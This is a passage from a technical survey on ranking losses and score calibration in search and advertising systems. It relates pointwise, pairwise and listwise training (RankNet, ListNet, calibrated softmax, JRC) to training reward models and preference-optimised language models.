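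Yan and colleagues also report a much larger gap on Web30K, with 0.4566 for the pointwise model and 0.5002 for softmax. The pointwise model was trained only on whether a document was relevant, while the softmax result is identical to the one for full grades. Much of the gap therefore probably comes from the discarded grades rather than the loss.

The advantage can also disappear over time. After five months of continuous training on Google's search advertising data, the softmax model ranked 1.8% worse than the pointwise one, measured by how often a clicked advertisement outranked an unclicked one. Yan and colleagues attribute this to the drift in its scores. Platt scaling restored the average predicted click rate but not the ranking.

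Differences between listwise losses can be as large as the gains over pointwise ones. Xia and colleagues generated lists of 15 items and measured the share of lists that each method ranked perfectly. ListMLE ranked 92% perfectly, while ListNet's results ranged from 77% to 92%, depending only on the formula that turned the items' positions into target scores. On OHSUMED, a benchmark with 106 queries, ListMLE scored significantly higher than ListNet on NDCG@5 and on most of the longer cut-offs up to 10.

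### Training reward models on rankings

With two responses per prompt, these losses are almost equivalent. RankNet and ListMLE both become the Bradley-Terry loss. If the preferred response has grade 1 and the other has grade 0, the softmax loss with targets $y_i/\sum_j y_j$ also becomes the Bradley-Terry loss, and LambdaRank multiplies that loss by 0.37 for every pair. Changing the loss only matters when annotators compare at least three responses to the same prompt, and many preference datasets don't include such comparisons.

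Some early projects collected longer rankings. For InstructGPT, a 2022 predecessor of ChatGPT, OpenAI asked annotators to rank four to nine responses to each prompt, then applied the Bradley-Terry loss to every pair in a ranking. A ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. When the researchers shuffled the pairs from all prompts together, the reward model overfitted in a single pass through the data, because each response appeared in up to eight separate updates. They therefore processed all the pairs from one prompt in a single update, as RankNet's developers had done for speed.

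The pairs from one ranking are not independent evidence. Four responses form six pairs, which could have 64 outcomes if they were judged separately, but there are only 24 ways to rank four responses. The Plackett-Luce model accounts for this by treating the ranking as one observation. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes training a reward model on rankings either by adding up the losses of all pairs or by fitting the Plackett-Luce model. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (2023) set out the second approach for language models, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that two early models, Starling 7B and 34B, used it.

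If people rank responses as the Plackett-Luce model assumes, then with enough data, fitting the model to whole rankings estimates the rewards more precisely than splitting each ranking into pairs. *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (2023) warns that some of the predicted benefit of longer rankings may be an artefact of this assumption. Under the model, an annotator who ranks five copies of response A together with five copies of response B provides the equivalent of several independent comparisons between them. A real person would probably decide once which response is better and put all five copies of it first.

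Few published experiments compare pairwise and listwise losses on matched data. Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs (2026) did so in *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, using three tasks for a simulated robot arm. They showed a vision-language model three, four or five images of the scene at a time and had it rank them by progress on the task. They trained one set of reward models on the rankings with the Plackett-Luce loss and another on all the implied pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss. Both sets used the same number and length of rankings, but each run generated its own images.

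| Images ranked | Opening a drawer: PL / BT | Closing a door: PL / BT | Pressing a button: PL / BT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 74% / 83% | 40% / 44% | 22% / 36% |
| 4 | 86% / 84% | 48% / 52% | 41% / 45% |
| 5 | 81% / 89% | 54% / 47% | 26% / 7% |

The figures are the success rates of robots trained with the Plackett-Luce (PL) and Bradley-Terry (BT) reward models, averaged over five runs. Bradley-Terry did better in six of the nine comparisons and averaged 54% overall, against 52% for Plackett-Luce. The largest difference, 26% against 7%, favoured Plackett-Luce and had a p-value of 0.045, but this rose to 0.405 after correction for the number of comparisons. With so few runs, only a very large advantage for either loss would have been detectable. Katkuri and colleagues also describe an earlier study by Lee, Yi and Oh in which splitting rankings into pairs worked better in practice than the full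 Plackett-Luce model, despite the theory.

Bailleux, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) found a much larger effect in *Explanation Quality Assessment as Ranking with Listwise Rewards*. They trained reward models to rank five explanations of why one sentence does or doesn't follow from another. With the DeBERTa-v3 network, NDCG@1 was 0.682 for a pointwise squared-error loss, 0.745 for RankNet and 0.812 for ListNet.

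There are good reasons to discount these numbers. People wrote only the best explanation in each group of five, and templates produced the other four, including one about penguins and umbrellas. RankNet was trained only on the order of the explanations, while ListNet also received their numerical scores. The paper also gives the same figures to three decimals for the squared-error loss and RankNet under two different networks, and it reports ListNet's NDCG@5 with the RoBERTa network as 0.996 in one table and 0.891 in another.

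The squared-error model may also have been a weak baseline. Its scores had only 9% of the spread of the true scores, and their rank correlation with the true scores was 0.51. A good least-squares fit with a correlation of about 0.5 should produce scores with about half the spread of the true ones. Bailleux and colleagues say reinforcement learning with the squared-error reward never converged because of this compression. Multiplying all the model's scores by ten would have widened the spread without changing any ranking, so the failure to converge is poor evidence that a listwise loss learns a better order.

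Two other projects used the Plackett-Luce model without comparing it with pairwise training. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) fits a linear version to rankings, using each response's scores on a written rubric as inputs. For responses from two of three language models, the fitted model's rankings agreed with those of existing reward models about as well as the reward models agreed with each other.

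*ResponseRank* (2025) ranks whole comparisons by how quickly annotators made them, assuming that a faster choice reflects a stronger preference. It adds a virtual item with a score of zero to each ranking to anchor preference strength, so zero means that neither response is better. This doesn't anchor the reward of a single response, because preference strength depends on the difference between two responses' rewards, and the prompt offset cancels in that difference.

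These experiments don't show whether a listwise loss would improve a reward model trained on human rankings of ordinary chatbot responses. Gains in search may not transfer to this setting either, because search lists contain dozens or hundreds of documents, while annotators rarely rank more than nine responses.

### Training the policy without a reward model

Some listwise methods train the language model itself. They build on direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues derived from the closed-form solution for KL-regularised training. Solving that formula for the reward gives

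$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

DPO puts this expression into the Bradley-Terry loss and adjusts the policy $\pi$ directly. Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ exactly, because it sums over every possible response, but it is the same for all responses to a prompt, so it cancels from the loss. Translation invariance is an advantage here, because a pointwise loss on the reward would need an estimate of $Z(x)$ for every prompt.

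Any of the losses in this section can replace the Bradley-Terry loss for the same reason. Listwise preference optimisation (LiPO), which researchers at Google and elsewhere proposed in 2024, treats $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ as a ranking score. Its main version weights each pair of responses much as LambdaRank does, and a separate model supplies the grades. In their tests on summarisation and dialogue, it did better than DPO. Jin and colleagues, whose comparison of retrievers with language models appeared earlier, similarly tried objectives based on ListMLE and LambdaRank. They also borrowed the use of hard negatives, wrong answers that look nearly right, from retriever training.

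*Contrastive Preference Learning* (2023) derives a Plackett-Luce loss for sequences of actions, such as a robot's movements. The loss scores each sequence by a discounted sum of $\alpha\log\pi$ over its actions, where $\alpha$ is a constant. Its basic form needs no reference policy.

Gains from these methods are evidence about trained policies, not about reward models. A policy can improve because it learned from more responses to each prompt, or from harder ones, even if a reward model trained on the same rankings would be no better at scoring new responses. The scores $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ have a fixed zero, the same one *MPO* gives each of its rewards, but that zero doesn't depend on whether a prompt's responses are excellent or useless.

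## Ranking losses that also fix the scale

Pointwise losses fix the level of a model's scores. Pairwise and listwise losses often rank better, but they don't fix the level of each query's scores. Advertising companies need good rankings and accurate click probabilities from the same model, so their engineers have looked for training methods that provide both, usually by adding a loss term that changes when all of a query's scores rise or fall together.

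### Adding a regression loss

In 2010 David Sculley proposed combined regression and ranking, which trains one model on a weighted sum of a pointwise loss and a pairwise loss. *Predicting accurate probabilities with a ranking loss* (Menon, Jiang and colleagues, 2012) reports that Sculley found the combined model generally ranked as well as one trained only to rank and sometimes predicted labels better than ordinary regression.

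Menon and colleagues instead did the two steps in sequence, training a model to rank and then using isotonic regression to turn its scores into probabilities. On the GCAT dataset, this gave a mean squared error of 0.0419, against 0.0557 for Sculley's method. Logistic regression followed by isotonic regression reached 0.0423, so nearly all of the gain came from the isotonic step, which they did not apply to Sculley's method. On hospital records, the two methods had almost the same error, at 0.0460 and 0.0461.

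They also prove that isotonic regression recovers the true probabilities from a model that ranks perfectly. But their ranking loss compares every positive example with every negative one, whereas a search ranker usually compares documents only within a query. Such a ranker can order every list perfectly even if each query's scores have a different offset, and isotonic regression can't remove those offsets. *CAIRO* (Zhao, Shi and Yang, 2026) also trains a model to rank and then applies isotonic regression, but for regression in general, to make models less sensitive to outliers. It would have the same limit if its ranking stage compared items only within groups.

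Another option is to keep two models. Hallman, in *Improving Pointwise Predictions with a Pairwise Ranker*, describes an eBay system that uses a small logistic regression to combine a pointwise model's score for an advertisement with the advertisement's rank under a pairwise model. The rank doesn't depend on the pairwise model's offsets, and the pointwise score sets the level of the combined prediction. In live use, the system raised click rates without reducing advertising revenue.

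### Scores that drift without limit

The free constant can cause trouble during training, before anyone uses the scores. Yan and colleagues explain that if every training step used the whole dataset, the updates would shrink to zero near the lowest loss and the scores would stop moving. In practice each step uses a small batch of queries, so the weights keep changing slightly, and so do the scores of every query, since all queries share these weights. Over a full pass through the data, the changes must leave the total loss roughly unchanged. Adding the same constant to every score meets this condition, and nothing in the loss reverses it. They conclude that the scores will usually move at a steady rate towards plus or minus infinity.

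Their argument shows that scores can drift without increasing the loss, not that they must, but they also observed drift. After 100,000 training steps on Istella, the average score was on the order of 10 with RankNet, 1,000 with the softmax loss and 10,000 with ApproxNDCG, a listwise loss that approximates NDCG. The final softmax scores had a root mean square error of about 4,100 against grades from 0 to 4.

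As scores grow, rounding eventually erases the small differences that determine the ranking. Near 10,000, consecutive 32-bit floating-point numbers are about 0.001 apart, while those in bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in neural network training, are 64 apart. Platt scaling can't restore the lost differences afterwards. Yan and colleagues also tried penalising large weights, which reduces the drift, but this did not calibrate the scores and could make the ranking worse.

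The Bradley-Terry loss is RankNet's loss, so a reward model that keeps training on new preferences has the same freedom to drift.

### Three ways to anchor the scores

Yan and colleagues tested three ways of holding the scores in place during training.

Their multi-objective method applies Sculley's idea to a neural network. It trains a single score on

$$\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{rank}}+(1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{regr}},$$

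where $\alpha$ is a weight between 0 and 1.

The multi-task method gives the network two output layers. One learns from the pointwise loss and supplies the scores the system uses. The other learns from the ranking loss, and the engineers discard it after training. The ranking loss therefore affects the final scores only through the layers both outputs share.

The reference-based method adds a virtual document to every list, with a score fixed at 0 and a label $y_0$ that is the same for all queries. Economists call such a fixed alternative an outside option, and some reward models use one too. With the softmax loss, the result is the calibrated softmax:

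$$\mathcal{L}=-\sum_i y_i\log\frac{e^{s_i}}{1+\sum_j e^{s_j}}-y_0\log\frac{1}{1+\sum_j e^{s_j}}.$$

The 1 in each denominator is $e^0$, the virtual document's contribution. Adding a constant to the real documents' scores now changes the loss, because the virtual document's score stays at 0.

A softmax loss is lowest when each document's share of the probability equals its share of the labels:

$$\frac{e^{s_i}}{1+\sum_j e^{s_j}}=\frac{y_i}{y_0+\sum_j y_j},\qquad \frac{1}{1+\sum_j e^{s_j}}=\frac{y_0}{y_0+\sum_j y_j}.$$

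Dividing the first equation by the second gives $e^{s_i}=y_i/y_0$, so $y_0e^{s_i}$ equals the label. If the labels vary at random, as clicks do, it equals the expected label. The scores are therefore scale calibrated, with $y_0e^{s}$ as the increasing function that converts them. $\blacksquare$

Suppose $y_0=0.5$, and two queries have two documents each. The second query's documents are half as likely to get a click as the first query's.

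| Query | Click probabilities | Gap under plain softmax | Scores under calibrated softmax |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.8 and 0.2 | 1.39 | 0.47 and −0.92 |
| Second | 0.4 and 0.1 | 1.39 | −0.22 and −1.61 |

Plain softmax determines only the gap between scores, which is $\ln 4$ for both queries. With the virtual document, the gap is still $\ln 4$, but the second query's scores are lower by $\ln 2$, as they should be for probabilities half as large.

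The virtual document also lets the loss use lists without clicks. If every label is 0, the plain softmax loss is 0 whatever the scores are. The calibrated softmax loss in that case is $y_0\log(1+\sum_j e^{s_j})$, which falls as the scores fall.

However, this anchor can be weak. Let $Y$ be the sum of a list's labels and $\hat{Y}$ the sum of the predictions $y_0e^{s_i}$. Raising all the scores by a small amount changes the calibrated softmax loss at the rate

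$$\frac{y_0(\hat{Y}-Y)}{y_0+\hat{Y}}.$$

For the pointwise logistic loss, the rate is $\hat{Y}-Y$, where $\hat{Y}$ is the sum of the logistic model's predicted probabilities. An average Web30K list has about 58 relevant documents. If a model predicts 64, the rate is 6 for the logistic loss but only 0.001 for the calibrated softmax with $y_0=0.01$. Yan and colleagues varied $y_0$ between 0.005 and 0.02 on Web30K, so their loss gave far more weight to the ranking than to the level.

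### Results on public data and Google's advertisements

The table gives results for predicting whether a document is relevant. Always predicting the overall share of relevant documents would give a log loss of about 0.693 on Web30K and 0.158 on Istella.

| Method | Web30K NDCG@10 | Web30K log loss | Istella NDCG@10 | Istella log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise | 0.4566 | 0.586 | 0.6379 | 0.060 |
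| Softmax | 0.5002 | 2.665 | 0.6978 | 2.521 |
| Softmax, then Platt scaling | 0.5002 | 0.618 | 0.6978 | 0.065 |
| Multi-objective | 0.4971 | 0.601 | 0.6857 | 0.062 |
| Multi-task | 0.4952 | 0.602 | 0.6615 | 0.064 |
| Calibrated softmax | 0.5014 | 0.627 | 0.6980 | 0.065 |

The pointwise model ranked poorly on Web30K, probably more because of its two-level labels than its loss. The calibrated softmax ranked as well as plain softmax, and its scores did not drift. On Web30K, though, its probabilities were less accurate than those from plain softmax with Platt scaling, so its main advantage over Platt scaling in these tests is stable training.

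Yan and colleagues also computed calibration error separately for each query. On Web30K it was 0.114 for the pointwise model, 0.149 after Platt scaling and 0.160 for the calibrated softmax. Each bin held only about 12 documents, so even if the true probabilities were one half and the model predicted them correctly, the measured error would be about 0.11 by chance. The pointwise model may therefore be about as well calibrated as this measure can detect.

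The results changed when the models had to predict full grades. On Web30K the multi-task method had the lowest mean squared error, 0.541 against 0.546 for the pointwise model, and it also ranked better. On Istella the multi-objective method had an error of 0.278, which is worse than the 0.245 or so that predicting the average grade for every document would give. A squared-error loss is lowest when a document's score equals its grade, while the softmax loss depends on the ratios between grades. The two losses can favor very different scores when 96% of the grades are 0.

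Varying $\alpha$ and $y_0$ produced a wide range of trade-offs between ranking and calibration for the multi-objective method. The multi-task method stayed close to good calibration, and the calibrated softmax stayed close to good ranking.

Yan and colleagues tested the multi-objective method on Google's search advertisements but lacked the resources to test the virtual document there. They measured ranking by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a clicked advertisement scores higher than an unclicked one for the same query. After five months of continuous training, the multi-objective method's AUC was 0.9% higher than the pointwise production model's, and its average predicted click rate was the same. Softmax alone had an AUC 1.8% lower than the production model's and predicted a click rate 99.6% lower. Yan and colleagues regard even a 0.5% gain in AUC as very significant for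 the business, and Google put the multi-objective method into use.

### When the two losses have different best scores

A weighted sum works best if the same scores minimise both losses. Bai and colleagues show that the usual combination lacks this property. For a document with click probability $P_i$, the pointwise logistic loss is lowest at

$$s_i=\log P_i-\log(1-P_i),$$

while the softmax loss is lowest at

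$$s_i=\log P_i+\text{a constant for the query}.$$

For click probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, the best gap between the scores is therefore 2.77 under the pointwise loss and 1.39 under softmax. With equal weights, the sum of the two losses is lowest at a gap of 1.94, which gives predicted probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27, an error that more data would not correct.

The conflict is smaller when clicks are rare. The two gaps differ by $\log\frac{1-P_2}{1-P_1}$, which is close to zero when both probabilities are small. For click probabilities of 0.02 and 0.005, the gaps are 1.40 and 1.39. This may be one reason the simple combination worked for Google's advertisements, which most users don't click. The conflict would be larger for a reward model trained on whether responses are acceptable, because acceptable responses are usually much more common than clicks on advertisements.

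Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *A Self-boosted Framework for Calibrated Ranking*, argue that RankNet's pairwise loss also conflicts with the pointwise loss, but their proof doesn't account for RankNet leaving out pairs with equal labels. The proof sets the predicted probability that the first document wins equal to the probability that only the first gets a click. If the two documents get clicks independently, with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, only the first gets a click with probability $0.8\times0.8=0.64$, and only the second with probability $0.2\times0.2=0.04$. Among the pairs that RankNet uses, the odds are therefore 16 to 1 in favor of the first document, and the best gap between the scores is $\ln 16=2.77$, the same as for the pointwise loss. The same calculation works for any two click probabilities, so adding RankNet to the logistic loss doesn't create this conflict.

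### A listwise loss that agrees with regression

Bai and colleagues remove the conflict by changing the listwise loss. They replace the exponential function in softmax with the logistic function $\sigma$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{list}}=-\frac{1}{\sum_j y_j}\sum_i y_i\log\frac{\sigma(s_i)}{\sum_j\sigma(s_j)}.$$

The fractions $\sigma(s_i)/\sum_j\sigma(s_j)$ add up to one, so this is still a cross-entropy. Its expected value is lowest when

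$$\frac{\sigma(s_i)}{\sum_j\sigma(s_j)}=\frac{P_i}{\sum_j P_j}.$$

The pointwise loss is lowest when $\sigma(s_i)=P_i$ for every document, which also satisfies this equation. A single set of scores therefore minimises both losses. $\blacksquare$

Used alone, the new listwise loss still doesn't fix the level of the predicted probabilities. It fixes only their ratios, so predictions of 0.4 and 0.1 fit the first query in the earlier example as well as 0.8 and 0.2 do. The pointwise loss is needed to determine which pair is right. On Web30K, the new listwise loss alone had a log loss of 1.168.

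The table compares NDCG@10 and log loss for four models. The last row gives the approximate log loss from always predicting each dataset's overall share of relevant documents.

| Training | Web30K | Yahoo | Istella |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise | 0.4626 / 0.600 | 0.6852 / 0.430 | 0.6560 / 0.061 |
| Softmax, then Platt scaling | 0.4578 / 0.610 | 0.6993 / 0.504 | 0.6839 / 0.063 |
| Pointwise plus softmax | 0.4665 / 0.624 | 0.7008 / 0.463 | 0.6861 / 0.064 |
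| Pointwise plus compatible loss | 0.4680 / 0.603 | 0.7050 / 0.419 | 0.6900 / 0.063 |
| Same prediction for every document | – / 0.693 | – / 0.526 | – / 0.158 |

The compatible loss gave the best ranking on all three datasets and better probabilities than the ordinary combination. On Yahoo its log loss was even lower than the pointwise model's, so learning to rank seems to have helped prediction there, though not on the other two datasets. Bai and colleagues chose the combined models by NDCG, so these figures may slightly understate how good the combined models' probabilities can be.

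The Yahoo results also show that a model can rank well and still predict relevance levels poorly. Softmax ranked well there, but after Platt scaling its log loss was 0.504, not much below the 0.526 from a constant prediction. The pointwise model ranked worse but reached 0.430. Score offsets that differ between queries would produce this result, because Platt scaling can't remove them. A non-logistic relation between score and relevance could also contribute.

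YouTube's search system used a pointwise click model. When its training data began to record which results appeared together on a page, a listwise loss became possible. In an offline test after about a week of training, adding a softmax loss raised NDCG@10 by 0.15% over the pointwise model but increased log loss by 0.13%. Adding the compatible loss raised NDCG@10 by 0.13% and increased log loss by only 0.03%. The area under the precision-recall curve, another measure of click prediction, fell by 0.37% with softmax and rose by 0.22% with the compatible loss. Bai and colleagues ruled out the softmax combination for production because it worsened click predictions. In a live test on millions of users, the compatible loss raised the click rate from search by 0.66% and reduced abandoned searches by 0.31%.

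### Two scores for each item

Sheng, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Joint Optimization of Ranking and Calibration with Contextualized Hybrid Model*, resolve the conflict by giving each advertisement two scores. Their method, JRC, was developed at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba. It produces a click score $f_1$ and a non-click score $f_0$, and predicts a click with probability

$$\hat{p}=\sigma(f_1-f_0).$$

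The pointwise loss applies to this probability. A separate ranking loss uses a softmax to compare each clicked advertisement's $f_1$ with the click scores of the other advertisements in the same context, such as one user's session. It compares each unclicked advertisement's $f_0$ with the other non-click scores in the same way.

Suppose two advertisements again have click probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. The ranking loss is lowest when their click scores differ by $\ln 4$ and their non-click scores by $-\ln 4$. The difference $f_1-f_0$ is then $2\ln 4\approx 2.77$ higher for the first advertisement than for the second, which is the same gap that minimises the pointwise loss. Adding a constant to all the click scores in a session doesn't change the ranking loss, so only the pointwise loss sets the overall level of $f_1-f_0$.

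On one day of Alibaba's production data, containing 1.8 billion records, JRC raised AUC within each user's results from the baseline's 0.6642 to 0.6705. ListNet reached 0.6714, but its log loss was 3.16, compared with 0.30 for JRC and the baseline. Most of JRC's gain depended on using sessions, which held 6.8 advertisements on average, as the context. Its AUC was 0.6654 when the context was everything in a training batch, 0.6651 when it was advertisements shown to users of the same gender, and 0.6661 when it was advertisements shown in the same position on the site. In a live test, JRC raised the click rate by 4.4% and revenue per thousand displays by 2.4%.

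Sheng and colleagues' tests on public data also bear on whether RankNet conflicts with the pointwise loss. Adding RankNet reduced log loss from 0.3683 to 0.3670 on Avazu and from 0.2223 to 0.2209 on Taobao, while adding ListNet raised it to 0.3694 and 0.2232. These small differences fit the calculation that RankNet and the pointwise loss have the same best gap. But Zhang and colleagues found that adding either one raised log loss slightly, by about the same amount, on data from the Chinese video app Kuaishou.

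### Separating calibration from ranking

Zhang and colleagues, who work mainly at Kuaishou, raise a practical objection to all these combinations. A ranking loss needs a query's items together in one training batch, so engineers can't reduce overfitting by shuffling items from different queries, as they can with a pointwise loss. Their self-boosted framework stores the scores that the live model gave to a query's items, along with the users' responses. During training, it compares each item's new score with the stored scores of the other items, so the items can sit in different batches. An unclicked item that the live model scored too highly produces a larger loss, which concentrates training on past mistakes.

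A second network then calibrates the scores. Its inputs are features of the query, including the user and the time, but not of the item. It uses these inputs to build a non-decreasing function made of 100 straight segments, which it applies to the ranking model's predicted probabilities. The function can't reverse the order within a query, but it can differ between queries, so it can correct query offsets as far as the query's features predict them. The calibration network's pointwise loss doesn't affect the ranking model.

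The table gives results on 372 million test records, with about nine items per query. The last column is the average predicted probability divided by the actual rate, so 1 is ideal.

| Method | NDCG@10 | Log loss | Predicted ÷ actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise | 0.7269 | 0.5612 | 1.02 |
| ListNet | 0.7303 | 2.9845 | 8.13 |
| ListNet, then Platt scaling | 0.7303 | 0.5627 | 1.04 |
| Pointwise plus ListNet | 0.7282 | 0.5621 | 1.03 |
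| Multi-task | 0.7276 | 0.5615 | 1.02 |
| Calibrated softmax | 0.7302 | 0.5678 | 1.15 |
| JRC | 0.7293 | 0.5619 | 0.99 |
| Pointwise plus compatible loss | 0.7298 | 0.5615 | 0.99 |
| Self-boosted framework | 0.7315 | 0.5610 | 1.01 |

The framework did best on ranking and log loss, but its separate calibration network contributed little. Applied to ListNet's scores, the network reduced log loss to 0.5621, only slightly below the 0.5627 from Platt scaling. Unlike on Yahoo, Platt scaling had already corrected most of the error with one map for all queries. The ranking gain came from the new pairwise loss, which raised NDCG@10 from 0.7279 to 0.7315 when it replaced an ordinary pairwise loss in the same combination. Shuffling probably doesn't explain all of that gain, because it raised the pointwise model's NDCG by only 0.0002.

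Bai, Zhang and colleagues later argued that straight segments fit the required function poorly. They replaced the segments with a neural network that can learn any smooth increasing function. Kuaishou now uses this network in its video search.

### Is the calibrated softmax calibrated?

The calibrated softmax overpredicted by 15% on Kuaishou's data and had a higher log loss than ListNet with Platt scaling. This seems to contradict the proof that its scores are scale calibrated.

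One possible explanation is the function that converts scores into probabilities. Zhang and colleagues describe a setup that applies the logistic function to every score, whereas the calibrated softmax requires $y_0e^s$. If they used the logistic function here too, an item with click probability $p$ would have a score of $\log(p/y_0)$ and a predicted probability of

$$\sigma\big(\log(p/y_0)\big)=\frac{p}{p+y_0}.$$

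This is too high whenever $p$ is below $1-y_0$. With $y_0=0.5$, a probability of 0.2 becomes 0.29. The error is in the right direction, but the paper doesn't report $y_0$ or whether this method had its own conversion. Computing $y_0e^s$ from the same scores would settle the question.

The weak anchor is another possible cause. The proof applies to scores that minimise the loss exactly, and a real network only approaches that minimum. Where $y_0$ is small, an error in the overall level of a list's scores barely changes the loss. Yan and colleagues' own results on Web30K are similar, since Platt scaling gave better probabilities there too. Zhang and colleagues describe their findings as consistent with the original ones.

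A developer who chooses the calibrated softmax for its stability should therefore still check its predictions against fresh labels. The conversion $y_0e^s$ can also produce invalid probabilities, because it exceeds 1 for any score $s$ above $\log(1/y_0)$.

### Language model rerankers that calibrate themselves

Some search systems now use a language model to rank several passages together. The model can compare the passages directly, but only a limited number fit into its input. A system with 100 candidates has to process them in groups, and scores from different groups may not be comparable even for the same query.

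*Self-Calibrated Listwise Reranking with Large Language Models* (Ren, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) has the model give each passage two scores. The list score also depends on the other passages in the group. The point score depends only on the query and the passage, because the model encodes each passage without access to the others. The model learns both scores with RankNet's loss from orderings that a larger language model produced, with 20 passages per query.

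Another RankNet loss trains the list scores to follow the order of the point scores. It compares passages across a whole training batch, including those for different queries. This loss starts only once the point scores for each query are spread out enough, because early in training they hardly distinguish good passages from bad ones. When ranking new results, the system uses only the list scores, so it can process each group once and sort all the candidates together.

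The method has a sound basis for comparing groups within a query, since a passage's point score is the same in every group, but not for comparing queries. The point scores are trained only on pairs within a query, which does not determine each query's offset. When the list scores are trained by comparing passages from different queries, they take on these offsets, with no outside label to check them against. The point scores' training is not pointwise, even though the model reads one passage at a time. The same is true of a reward model that reads one response at a time but is trained only on preferences between responses to the same prompt.

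## Training reward models on absolute as well as relative judgements

Developers can anchor a reward model's scores by training it on absolute labels as well as preferences, much as advertising companies combine a ranking loss with click prediction. The table shows what sets the zero point of the scale in several kinds of reward model, and the closest method in search.

| Reward model training | What fixes the zero | Closest method in search |
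|---|---|---|
| Regression on ratings | The ratings | Pointwise loss |
| Ratings first, preferences second | Nothing, once the second stage starts | The reverse of ranking first and calibrating afterwards |
| Ratings and preferences together, with separate outputs | The ratings, but only for the rating outputs | Multi-task method |
| Ordinal regression on user reactions | The reactions | Pointwise loss on clicks |
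| Preferences with an option to reject every response | The rejection option, which scores 0 | Virtual document |
| Preferences plus two quality thresholds | The thresholds | Relevance grades |
| Preferences plus a penalty on the average score | A convention | Measures against drift |

### Ratings and preferences for the same responses

Public datasets usually contain either ratings or preferences, which makes it hard to compare the two kinds of training. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin et al., 2025) provides both for the same prompts and responses. Annotators rated each of two responses from 0 to 4 on helpfulness and four other attributes. They then chose the better response and marked it as slightly better, better or much better. The researchers dropped pairs on which the annotators disagreed widely or had no clear overall preference, leaving 6,766 pairs for training.

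All the reward models started from the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. The model trained only by regression on the helpfulness ratings scored 93.0 on RewardBench. The table gives the scores for three preference losses, with training started from either the language model or the regression model. The margin loss is Llama 2's, with the strength of the preference, from 1 to 3, as the margin. The scaled loss multiplies the Bradley-Terry loss by that strength.

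| Preference loss | From the language model | From the regression model |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| With margin | 91.5 | 93.0 |
| Scaled | 92.7 | 93.7 |

The best model trained only on preferences, at 92.7, was therefore about as accurate as the one trained only on ratings. Training on both raised the score to 93.7. Moving the weights further in the direction they had moved during the second stage raised it to 94.1, the highest on the leaderboard in October 2024. These gains are small, and a score near 93% on 2,985 pairs has a standard error of about half a point. Wang and colleagues also reported the checkpoint with the best RewardBench score from each training run, which favours lucky results.

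Two other results suggest that the preferences added information. When two responses had the same helpfulness rating, the annotators still preferred one of them 45.5% of the time. When the second stage used preferences derived from the ratings instead of the annotators' own, the score was 92.9, no better than with regression alone.

However, the second stage doesn't preserve the scale learned in the first. The regression model predicted ratings from 0 to 4, while the final model's scores on RewardBench ran from −33.5 to 2.7. Scores may also not be comparable across prompts, because nothing in the second stage stops one prompt's scores from shifting relative to another's. The multi-objective method from search limits such shifts by keeping the regression loss active throughout training. Wang and colleagues point out that a response scoring −15 was equally likely to be the better or the worse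 of its pair, and conclude that its score means little by itself. This is weaker evidence, because even a perfectly comparable scale has some score at which this is true.

The scaled loss can also change the unit. Suppose annotators prefer the first response with probability $p$, with average strength $m_1$ when they prefer it and $m_2$ when they prefer the other. The loss is lowest when

$$\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big)=\frac{p\,m_1}{p\,m_1+(1-p)\,m_2}.$$

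If $p=0.75$, $m_1=2$ and $m_2=1$, the model learns a win probability of 86% instead of 75%. A model trained with this loss can therefore be accurate without being pairwise calibrated.

Wang and colleagues recommend regression models for filtering training data by an absolute threshold, and Bradley-Terry models for reinforcement learning. RewardBench can't test the first recommendation because it only compares responses to the same prompt. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested selection across prompts directly, and also trained matched models on average ratings. In their results for existing reward models, the scores of models trained on ratings also differed greatly between prompts, which is a reason for caution.

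### Training on both at once

In *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) train one network on both ratings and preferences. One output learns from preferences with the Bradley-Terry loss, while several others learn to predict attribute ratings with a squared-error loss. All the outputs are linear functions of the same internal features. This is close to the multi-task method in search, except that developers can use the preference output, the average predicted rating, or an average of the two.

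Only the average predicted rating has an anchor. To see why, add the same vector $g(x)$ to the features of every response to a prompt, with $g(x)$ at right angles to the weights of all the rating outputs. The predicted ratings don't change. The preference output $r_s(x,y)$ shifts by the same amount for every response to that prompt, so the score differences don't change either. Both losses stay the same while the prompt offset moves. The only exception is when the preference output's weights are a combination of the rating outputs' weights, which leaves no such shift. $\blacksquare$

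The paper proves that, under certain assumptions, there are constants $c$ and $\varepsilon$ such that every response's average predicted rating is at least $c\,r_s(x,y)-\varepsilon$. One assumption is that features are bounded, which makes both scores bounded, so a large enough $\varepsilon$ satisfies the inequality for any $c$. The theorem is therefore useful for comparisons across prompts only when $\varepsilon$ is small.

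Ratings can still improve the ranking within each prompt. Zhang and colleagues tested this with a 2-billion-parameter model on prompts from a different source than the reward model's training data. They used both best-of-n, with up to 405 samples, and reinforcement learning, and judged the results with a larger reward model. Training on ratings and preferences together did better than training on preferences alone, and using only the preference output worked about as well as averaging it with the predicted ratings. Adding a constant to every score for a prompt changes neither the best-of-n choice nor the optimum of KL-regularised training, so the gain must come from better comparisons between responses to the same prompt.

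### User reactions as labels

Chatbot users sometimes reveal what they think of a response in their next message, by thanking the chatbot or pointing out a mistake. In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on 186,000 such reactions from WildChat, a public collection of conversations. They used a language model, gpt-oss-120b, to sort the reactions into rejection (1), correction of an error (2), positive engagement (3) and clear satisfaction (4), and left out neutral reactions.

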